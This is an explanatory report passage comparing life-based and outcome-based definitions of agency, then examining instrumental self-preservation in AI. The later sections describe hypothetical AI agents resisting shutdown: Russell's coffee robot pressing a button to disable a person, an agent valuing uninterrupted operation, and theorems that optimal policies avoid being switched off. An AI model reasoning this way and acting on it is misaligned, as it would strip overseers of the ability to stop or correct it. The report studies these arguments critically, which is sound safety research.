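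The defender might be safer making the weaker claim that a system has to maintain itself in order to have any goals, but that those goals can be about anything, including its own death. This deals with the bee, the salmon and the father. But it also weakens the case for the third premise. That case relied on the threat of breaking down to explain what makes one result a success and another a failure. If the hunger striker can succeed by starving, then something other than her metabolism sets the standard for her success, and the defender needs to explain why the same thing could not occur in a system without a metabolism.

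### Whether avoiding death is enough

The many goals that neither help nor harm survival are also a problem. Barrett points out in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that enactive definitions of a norm are purely *proscriptive*. They classify some states as bad because they threaten the system, but don't distinguish among the states in which it can survive. By this standard, a well-fed animal does no better by playing all afternoon than by lying in the shade.

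Barrett doubts that precariousness can ground positive norms. The fact that a thing might cease to exist does not by itself show that it values existing, let alone growing or enjoying itself. In his reading, Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity doesn't help, because an adaptive system aims only to restore itself after a disturbance, and ends up better organized than before only by luck. Barrett also recognizes that enactive theorists can't simply add positive norms, because norms that aim beyond persistence seem to conflict with autonomy, which was supposed to make the system's norms its own.

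In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert give a partial answer by simulating a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients. They wanted to define viability as a matter of degree and allow for recoverable failures, so that a system could do worse without immediately dying. This improves on a simple distinction between life and death, but every degree still measures how well the system is staying alive. The model therefore doesn't explain why anyone would want to write a symphony, or why a system would have a drive to hit a target.

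### Flames, storms and the autogen

A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if it stops doing so. This is awkward for the explanation behind the third premise, because if the risk of ceasing to exist turns an effect into a success or a failure, the flame ought to have norms too. It isn't a counterexample to the premise itself, which doesn't claim that *every* system of this kind generates norms.

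Di Paolo's answer is again that a flame has no mechanism for detecting and correcting a decline. Other theorists look at whether the parts of a system sustain one another. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) credits Mossio, Moreno and others with sharpening the contrast between organisms and things like candle flames, hurricanes and the water cycle. They require closure among *constraints*, the structures that channel a flow of matter or energy without being consumed by it. In a cell, the membrane and the enzymes are constraints, and each depends on others for its upkeep. A candle's wick channels the wax, but the flame didn't make the wick and slowly destroys it.

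*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, between outside forces and internal drives. Gravity drives a river and the sun's energy drives a hurricane, whereas evolution has given organisms an internal drive to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves. The difference must lie in the internal organization that makes a bacterium seek out sugar, since the sugar itself comes from outside. If evolution turned a flow of energy into a drive, then a history of selection is part of what makes it a drive, much as Millikan and Neander would expect.

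Some critics think that autopoiesis is not enough to explain purpose. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that its defining features also fit non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up that reaction. He and Terrence Deacon favour a different minimal model called the *autogen*, in which a set of molecules speed up one another's production and a by-product of those reactions assembles itself into a shell, as the proteins of a virus do. The shell encloses the molecules, which keeps them from drifting apart and stops the reactions from using up their raw materials. If something breaks the shell open where more raw material is available, the reactions start again and build a new one.

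García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, call the autogen a proof of principle for a simple form of purposive causation and say the description is detailed enough for someone to build one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) compares the autogen with models from thermodynamics. Those models can identify a self-maintaining state by its steady production of entropy, which is roughly the disorder it gives off as it uses energy, but they assume that the constraint that makes this use of energy productive already exists. An autogen has to build that constraint itself, so its norms are "produced rather than borrowed".

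Of the three approaches, the autogen gives the clearest account of how a system could come to have something at stake without a designer. But its only norm is still persistence, so Barrett's doubt applies to it too. A model of this sort can at most show how norms might first have arisen, not that they arise in no other way.

Babcock and McShea would count the storm as an agent, if only slightly. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, they define goals without appealing to norms. They call a thing goal-directed if it returns to its path after a disturbance (*persistence*) and finds that path from various starting points (*plasticity*). They think a larger field outside the thing guides it. For example, a dung beetle walks away from the dung pile in a straight line, steering by polarized light from the sky. When experimenters used small shields to hide the sky from beetles, the beetles could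 no longer find their way off the pile. Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed on this theory, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

Babcock and McShea treat agency as a separate matter, which depends on how far larger structures inside a thing control its smaller parts. A rock has almost no agency. A hurricane has some, because its overall rotation directs the formation of the eye. A bacterium has more. Oddly, the theory implies that a bacterium in plain water has more agency than one swimming towards sugar, because nothing outside it is steering it, although they note that the bacterium in plain water "ultimately starves". They accept that this strips agency of some of its normative content, and they count that as a virtue of the theory.

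So they reject the first premise of the life-based argument, that an agent acts by norms. But if "goal-directed" covers a rock in a well, it is a very weak description. The beetle experiment does support a modest point, however: the researchers could work out what kept the beetles on course, and how to throw them off it, without deciding whether anything mattered to a beetle.

### Whose goals they are

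If the life-based argument is sound, the goal of hitting the target belongs to the people who built and launched the missile, and the missile has no goals of its own. Knowing this would help a court decide who was to blame for a strike. The argument would also mean that a miss is bad for the people who fired the missile, or good for the people it was aimed at, but never bad for the missile.

Even if the argument is right, the missile would fly the same way. None of the four steps is about how many obstacles a system can get around, how long it keeps trying or how much damage it does on the way. A bacterium would have goals of its own, but a little disinfectant would still kill it. The warehouse robot would still carry its parcels to the window, even though it would have no goals of its own.

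## Agency as the pursuit of outcomes

People who use the outcome-based criterion are trying to capture how reliably a system reaches an outcome. That reliability matters to someone standing between the warehouse robot and its sunny window. The loosest definitions depend only on the outcome, while the strictest cover only systems that plan, understand the world and have the skills to change it.

### Optimization power

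Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits within the space of everything that could have happened. The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst by the standards of whatever is doing the steering. One then counts the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, divides by the total and takes a logarithm:

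- optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a factory's control panel has 20 on-off switches, which allow 2²⁰ settings. An engineer who wants to waste as little material as possible finds a setting that only 15 others equal or beat. Counting hers, 16 of the 2²⁰ settings, or 1 in 2¹⁶, are at least that good, so her optimization power is 16 bits. Someone flipping the switches at random would do as well about once in 65,536 tries. If she had found the single best setting, she would have scored 20 bits.

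Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, which is often wrong. Someone who tries to keep the Sahara dry deserves little credit for a dry day, because the day would probably have been dry anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least that well by default.

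Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that nothing was optimizing, so a high score is evidence that something was. He defines intelligence separately, as efficient optimization across many domains. A program that only plays chess can score highly without being intelligent in this sense.

The measure doesn't account for how hard the result was to get. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that produces the best possible world by your standards and one that produces a taco. Their scores differ enormously, which seems wrong if the aim is to measure ability. This matters less to someone worried about harm, since a button that launches missiles is dangerous however easy it is to press. A more serious limitation for forecasting is that a score describes one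 result on one occasion. We can't tell from the engineer's 16 bits whether she would find a good setting again if someone rewired the panel.

### Optimizing systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, to one in a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances.

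One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is correct. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses eventually settle near 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next few steps start to bring it back down. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Flint claims that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent, which isn't quite right. A guess of −1 would lead to the negative root, and a guess of 0 would stop the program at once because the slope there is zero. These exceptions fit his broader point that every basin of attraction, the set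 of states from which a system reaches its target, has limits.

He also imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some walls overnight, the builders put them back up the next day. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water, which the AI researcher Daniel Filan raised as a test for definitions of optimization, is not one either. The cap keeps the water in, but nothing would bring back a drop that got out.

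On this definition, an animal whose wounds heal is optimizing, since it moves from many injured states towards a few healthy ones, but a rock that merely persists on a beach is not. Staying alive is only one possible target, so a system can be an optimizer without having it.

The sealed chamber would eventually run out of power, and the builders would die. To deal with this, Flint suggests that the definition could either assume an outside source of power or require only that the system move towards its target up to some time T. Under either version, a system doesn't have to keep itself running. With the time limit, a missile can be part of an optimizing system until impact.

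Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales:

- *Robustness* is the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a fence across the slope. If a capable robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the fence.
- *Duality* is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. When a robot moves a vase, the two are easy to tell apart. A tree can't be divided in this way.
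- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change would send the system towards a different target without making it less robust. A few altered memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make the ball roll to another place. A tree is intermediate, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells.

Adding a robot to the valley makes the system more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. Flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, but it is hard to stop a ball from rolling downhill with a change that small.

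Retargetability has the clearest bearing on misuse. New coordinates can send a missile to another city, and changing one sentence in a language-model agent's instructions might make it exploit security holes instead of repairing them. However, low retargetability alone doesn't make a system safe, because people can't correct a system they can't redirect.

Flint places optimizing systems between a wider class, AI services, and a narrower one, goal-directed agents. The term "AI services" comes from Eric Drexler, who argued that goal-directed agents are a tiny fraction of possible intelligent systems. A neural network that identifies faces is an AI service but not an optimizing system, while a robot with the goal of moving a ball is a goal-directed agent. A tree is an optimizing system but neither a goal-directed agent nor an AI service, so the classes don't nest quite as neatly as Flint suggests.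 The theorist Vanessa Kosoy objects that his definition of optimizing systems would also cover pandemics. Some researchers accept this kind of breadth, including Dovetail, who are willing to call even simple systems like the ball and valley optimizers but regard agents as the more interesting kind.

### Whether the system would change course

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, given what the system observes. The definition is also meant to exclude accidents, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit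 counts as an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts heading left, it had been going right because the cheese was usually there. More ice should also change which way it heads, because if it slipped the wrong way most of the time, it would do better to set off away from the cheese.

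A further experiment distinguishes goals from means. The experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues use this approach to check a proposal for safer content recommendation. Everitt, one of the co-authors, had previously suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers build the model from data on past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, such a recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The definition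 thus exposes a possible flaw in a safety argument without referring to what keeps the recommender running.

By this test, a finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained reinforcement learning policy is usually not an agent by itself, because its settings are frozen, but it is one together with its training process, which adapts to a changed environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This resembles the life-based complaint that a machine's goals belong to its makers, but it is based on the machine's failure to adapt rather than its lack of self-maintenance.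 A thermostat that learned to cope with the rewired heater would pass the test even if it maintained none of its own parts.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) argues that agency should come in degrees. It also criticises the earlier test as partly arbitrary, because the test depends on the modeller labelling some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with those labels but not in an equivalent diagram without them.

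Their alternative, a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. To calculate it, one starts with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and works out how systems at every level of competence would behave if they were pursuing it. Each hypothetical system behaves as randomly as its level of competence allows, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The score is how much better the best-fitting hypothesis predicts the actual behaviour than random guessing does.

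Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes the right way 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. In the model, the probability of each move is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility it leads to and β represents the mouse's competence. Setting β to the natural logarithm of 2 makes the correct move four times as likely as the wrong one, which matches the 80%. The calculation then compares average log probabilities:

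- best-fitting model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- random guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the outcome.

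MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where a program had to reach a goal while wind blew it towards a cliff. When they had a computer search for the utility function that best fitted the program's behaviour, a program that moved at random 10% of the time scored about 26, and one that did so 90% of the time scored less than 0.1. The experiments are small, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical for more complex systems. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so observation alone is not enough.

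The measure describes behaviour only under the tested conditions. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single early choice takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with interventions like those Kenton's group uses, since a system's true goals should still predict its behaviour when conditions change.

### Planning, knowledge and power

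*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton's definition under the name *functional agency*, which concerns how a system works and leaves aside whether it has experiences. Among other things, the system must be able to choose actions that serve a given objective and represent how actions relate to outcomes. Requiring a model of outcomes goes beyond Kenton's definition, because Kenton's mouse could pass the adaptation test by trial and error.

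*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. How much agency a system has depends on its goal-directedness, its intelligence and its *affordances*, which are the actions open to it. The paper's example of an intelligent being without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed. This example is slightly inaccurate, because many such patients can communicate by moving their eyes. Their ability to communicate supports another point in the paper, that an AI confined to a sealed computer can still affect the world if it can talk to its operators.

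Breaking agency into parts also suggests several ways to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting an AI's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions and keeping it from planning far ahead. They also propose an AI that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. They worry that a capable agent might try to preserve itself as a means to its other goals, but their definition of agency does not include self-preservation.

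The philosopher Joe Carlsmith picked out a narrower class of systems in a 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. These systems make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They have *strategic awareness*, meaning those models represent reasonably well what gaining or keeping power would achieve. They also have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith was describing the systems that worried him most, and his account doesn't imply that less capable systems aren't agents.

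### The ball, the missile and the language-model agent

None of the definitions in this section requires a system to produce, repair or power itself, but they classify some cases differently. Most of the sources do not discuss the missile or the language-model agent, so several of the verdicts below are this report's own applications of the definitions.

| Definition | Ball in a valley | Guided missile | Language-model agent repairing software |
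|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | High, if low ground ranks first | High, if hits rank first | High, if working software ranks first |
| Optimizing system | Yes, but weakly | Yes, until impact | Yes, while its servers run |
| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | Only with its designers | Depends on what counts as adapting |
| Predictable from a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the goal is working software |
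| Observes and acts to achieve goals | No | Yes, to a small degree | Yes, to a greater degree |
| Plans, with strategic awareness and advanced capability | No | No | Depends on the model |

If the bottom of the valley is equally likely to be to the left or the right, and the ball always rolls towards it, the ball scores 0.69 on the prediction-based measure, the same as the perfect mouse. It scores this high because the measure compares the goal hypothesis only with random movement, and not with gravity, which predicts the ball's path just as well. Yudkowsky had added a condition that deals with such cases, which is that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. For example, if a coin always lands heads, saying that it *wants* to land heads adds nothing.

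That condition makes whether a system counts as an agent depend on the observer. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to attribute goals to it. Barandiaran and colleagues would find this unacceptable, since they set out to identify agents without relying on an observer. But it is less of a problem for a definition meant for safety, because anyone who has to predict what a system will do is already an observer with limited knowledge.

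The missile resembles the thermostat. If a mechanic connected its steering fins backwards, an ordinary guidance system would keep steering it away from the target. The designers would have written different software if they had known about the fins, so on Kenton's definition the agent is the missile together with its designers. This applies the test correctly, but it is a poor guide to the danger from a missile whose fins work, because once launched, that missile will follow its target whether or not the designers are still around to adapt.

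The language-model agent is harder to classify because it can change its behavior while the model's internal settings usually stay fixed, and fixed settings are the reason a frozen reinforcement learner fails. Suppose a command that used to save a file now deletes it. The agent may notice the missing file, record the problem and use a different command from then on. One could describe this as a new policy or as the same policy responding to new information. The first description seems better if the agent's notes change its behavior in the way repeated trials changed the mouse's. The system would then count as an agent without any retraining, although nothing it does keeps its servers running.

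### Where the preference ordering comes from

To calculate optimization power, someone has to supply a preference ordering, and a badly chosen one can make anything look like an optimizer. Suppose you toss a coin 30 times and get a random-looking string of heads and tails. If the ordering puts that exact string first, the coin scores 30 bits. Dovetail note that one can claim any system was optimizing for exactly what it did. They don't think this seriously threatens the idea of optimization, but they expect a good definition to explain why the claim is empty.

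Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences has to shorten the description of what happens. To say that a mind wanted this particular string, you have to spell out the whole string, so you save nothing. But the short statement that a chess player wants to win helps you predict the outcomes of many games. When the preferences are unknown, you use some of the evidence to infer them, and the theory has to predict enough of the rest to justify the added complexity.

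MacDermott and colleagues take a different precaution by excluding the system's own actions from the outcomes it might be pursuing. Otherwise, every system that behaves predictably would get the maximum score for aiming to do exactly what it does. For the same reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. It would be more informative to ask whether the model's commands are directed towards software that passes its tests.

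An observer can also supply a sensible but wrong ordering. The warehouse robot that carries parcels to the window is incompetent by the engineers' ordering but a reliable optimizer by one that ranks bright places first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be misleadingly low when a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because people do not guard against goals they have not thought of.

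Searching through many utility functions helps somewhat. In the grid experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. The program's score for pursuing the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a bigger target is easier to hit by accident. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed above 30. The program was heading for the nearest goal squares, and the search found this narrower aim without anyone suggesting it. But the search covered only utility functions of the variables the researchers had chosen.

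A ranking also omits how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best. Utilities can capture this difference, but their scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the score shouldn't depend on that choice. One proposal in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this problem by measuring utilities relative to the worst outcome. But adding a worse outcome to the list then changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is unaffected by rescaling, but it measures how well a goal explains behaviour, not how much the system achieves.

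### Solvers that get there in one step

A different problem with Flint's definition is that it applies to systems that move towards a target over time, and some things that look like optimizers don't do so in any obvious way. Suppose a program has to find the value of x that minimizes x² − 6x + 10. It could start with a guess and adjust it repeatedly, as the square-root program does. Or it could use calculus, set the slope 2x − 6 equal to zero, and get x = 3 directly. Both programs solve the same optimization problem, but the calculus program never has a rough answer that it improves. If someone changed the 6 to an 8 halfway through the algebra, it would output 4, and nothing would correct the error.

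Flint could accept that the program that uses calculus is not an optimizing system, since he already excludes the neural network that recognizes faces. This may be a reasonable classification, but it excludes some systems that matter for safety. An artillery computer can calculate a gun's angle once, and the shell may destroy its target even though it can't correct its course after leaving the barrel. A language model could write a complete plan for a cyberattack in a single response and then do nothing more.

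One way to include such cases is to evaluate the plan and the attacker who follows it as a single system. The attacker will try again when a step fails, so the system tends towards a successful attack. But this weakens the classification, because almost any useful tool becomes part of an optimizing system once somebody uses it persistently.

Optimization power is easier to apply here, since it depends only on the result and the odds of doing as well by default. Bengio and colleagues' account also covers both kinds of solver, since it allows for explicit planning, as when a chess program compares many sequences of moves, and implicit planning, as when a neural network proposes a move instantly. In an actual game, even the network sees the board again after each reply, so it can recover from a surprise on its next move, although it computes each move in a single step.

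## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

A system that doesn't produce or repair its own parts usually still has a reason to keep operating until it achieves its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

An agent may preserve itself because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces this argument to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Survival is the most obvious candidate, and others include gathering resources and preventing anyone from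 changing one's goals. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, Bostrom writes that even agents that "do not care intrinsically about their own survival" would often care about it to some degree as a means to their final goals.

If he is right, systems that meet the outcome-based criterion will sometimes behave like systems that meet the life-based one. They might guard their power supply or resist interruption, but they would do so for a different reason and stop under different circumstances.

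### How much staying in operation is worth

Suppose a language-model agent needs ten steps to repair some software. At each step there is a 2% chance that someone stops it, and otherwise it always finishes. Its chance of finishing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Preventing every interruption would raise that to 1, so staying in operation is worth up to about 0.18 of the value of the finished repair. If tampering with the off switch would lose more value than that, perhaps because the operators would notice and cancel the project, an agent whose only goal is the repair should leave the switch alone.

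Now suppose the operators start a replacement whenever they stop the agent, and the replacement finishes the repair nine times in ten. The repair fails only if someone stops the agent and the replacement fails, which has a probability of about 0.18 × 0.1, or 0.018. Staying in operation is then worth only a tenth as much to the agent as before, and it would be worth nothing if the replacement always succeeded.

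The value of staying in operation also depends on how much work is left. With one step left and no replacement, the value is 0.02. For a task of a hundred steps, the chance of finishing without interruption falls to 13%, so the value can be as high as 0.87. With an open-ended goal, such as keeping a website online, there is always a reason to stay in operation.

Self-preservation of this kind is therefore conditional. It also requires the system to take into account that it could be stopped and to have some way of preventing that. An essay published by Human Progress points out that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. A chess engine can only choose moves on the board, and none of them can prevent a shutdown.

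### When survival and the goal conflict

A cell's self-maintenance is constitutive, meaning that it makes the cell what it is. It doesn't end when some job is done, and replacing the cell doesn't accomplish the same thing. A bacterium that starves is dead even if a healthy one nearby carries on the species. The software agent's goal, by contrast, is still achieved if another program completes the repair.

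The difference is clearest when survival and the goal conflict. Suppose the coffee robot can deliver the coffee only by wrecking itself. If delivering coffee is its only goal, it will do so, much as a guided missile destroys itself when it hits its target. If it stays intact instead, it must value its survival for some reason other than delivering coffee.

The honeybee that dies by stinging complicates this test, but unlike the robot, she had to maintain herself to exist as a bee. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, describing today's coding agents as sophisticated automation and reserving "life-like autonomy" for agents that act to continue their own existence.

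### Whether a machine needs an instinct to survive

In the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator," the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against fears of an AI takeover. They wrote that animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems, and that intelligence helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't supply them. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to evolve a survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them. They added that even intelligent animals don't always seek dominance, citing female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

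Russell replied in a public online discussion with a small mathematical model. In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, with a nonzero probability that can be arbitrarily small, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best policy for getting the coffee is to press the button. Nothing in the model represents hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

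Zador objected that attacking people is rarely a good solution in practice, because people retaliate. He compared it to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer most people would give. Russell said he had only claimed that the policy was optimal in the model as he defined it. That is enough to show that a machine can have a reason to disable someone without having a survival instinct. But pressing the button has no penalty for the robot in the model, so any risk of shutdown, however small, makes it worth pressing. The model therefore doesn't show how often interference would be worthwhile for a real machine.

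LeCun said he understood the instrumental argument but thought it applied only if designers were very foolish. He argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, that people would build safeguards into its objective, and that they could correct the objective if it went wrong. His first point is right for a robot that makes one delivery, but a robot ordered to bring coffee every morning would still have a reason to protect itself after each delivery, because it has to make another the next day.

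He also argued that goals adopted as a means to other goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, and cited orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, as evidence. The example doesn't establish this, because orangutans may have little to gain from dominating one another, but they still avoid being killed.

Russell thought companies already gave powerful systems the wrong objectives. His example was Facebook, which had once tried to maximize clicks. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook dropped that objective, and he saw this as an ordinary case of people noticing a problem and fixing it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that the dispute was about whether people could deal with machines whose objectives didn't match their own, and how sure of that they needed to be.

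The two sides meant different things by self-preservation. LeCun and Zador's article was about an instinct, a drive to survive that exists before any particular task, as it does in animals. Russell meant a step that a machine might take to achieve some other goal. A machine could lack the instinct and still take that step, so the evolutionary argument doesn't refute Russell's point even if it is correct. His model also gives no reason to think that a machine would value its existence for its own sake. The two sides still disagreed about whether designers can reliably write goals that give a machine no reason to interfere with its off switch.

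Human Progress recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. In the repair example, such a goal would remove the 0.18, because an interrupted repair would no longer count as a failure. The essay also suggests cutting a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. This penalty would not deter a system that also gets no reward when someone stops it before it finishes, because it would lose nothing by resisting.

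### What the theorems prove

Russell's model has one goal and one person with a switch. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how often it is best to avoid shutdown when the machine's goal is unknown. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which actions lead from one state to another and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

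A hypothetical robot must end up permanently either switched off or parked in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, and being off gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. More assignments favor staying on only because the robot has three ways to stay on and one way to be off.

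The general proof relies on the same kind of swap. Exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for some other lasting state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions, it is best not to let the ghosts kill the player straight away, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's own scoring.

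They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states can expect 2/3. In this sense, staying alive gives an agent more power than dying, whatever its goal.

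However, we can't learn which reward functions engineers will choose by counting them. If engineers reward the robot for switching off when asked, it doesn't matter that most other reward functions favour staying on. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

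Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that trained systems are very likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however that function behaves in new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in unfamiliar situations too. This is a good reason to reject the assumption, but we would still have to test what a particular model has learned.

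### Survival as a way of keeping options open

Tarsney considers an agent that has random preferences among final outcomes and chooses whatever has the highest expected value by those preferences. He does not assume that the agent adds up rewards over time. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it could bring about everything it could in the other situation, and more. Once an agent is destroyed, it can make no more choices, so the probabilities of the final outcomes are fixed. A surviving agent could usually get the same probabilities by doing nothing. Survival therefore usually gives the agent at least as many options as destruction, and an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose it.

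Suppose workers will paint the laboratory red, white or blue with equal probability if someone switches a robot off. If the robot stays on, it can shift those probabilities a little in any direction. Any robot that prefers some colours to others would be better off staying on. Tarsney proves that in cases like this, an agent with random preferences will choose survival with probability 1, and would even take a small enough risk to secure it. But if switching the robot off guarantees white walls, a robot that likes white best has nothing to gain by staying on.

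Tarsney admits it is an idealization to assume that a surviving agent can always recreate the results of its own death by doing nothing. The assumption can fail in the repair example, because the operators start a replacement if they stop the agent, but nobody does the repair if the agent survives and sits idle. Neither situation then offers everything the other does, so this result can't be used to predict which the agent will choose.

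Most real decisions involve trade-offs of this kind. Tarsney proves that if most goals favour having more power on some measure, that measure can't rank every pair of options, so we often can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will do. He thinks it should be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to *The Veto Variable*, he argues that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. He finds biases towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards options that leave more choices open later. Tarsney reports that Gallow doesn't count power-seeking as a convergent goal and warns against defining power in a way that makes it useful by definition. Their disagreement over survival may be small, since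 "more likely than not" already describes a bias, and an agent that survives usually has more choices later.

### From having a reason to acting on it

An agent may not try to survive even if survival would help it reach a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes between what would make a goal more likely to succeed and what an agent will do. Agents can have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. If the software agent also wants to respect its operators' wishes, and values this at more than 0.18 of a finished repair, it will let them stop it.

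Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will reliably prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to stop should change what the agent expects, because the request may carry information. If the operators urgently tell the software agent to halt, they may have noticed that it is about to delete customer records, and an agent that cares about the records would then want to stop. This reply doesn't work for an agent that cares only about the repair, but Thorstad says that anyone predicting catastrophe needs to argue that agents will be that indifferent.

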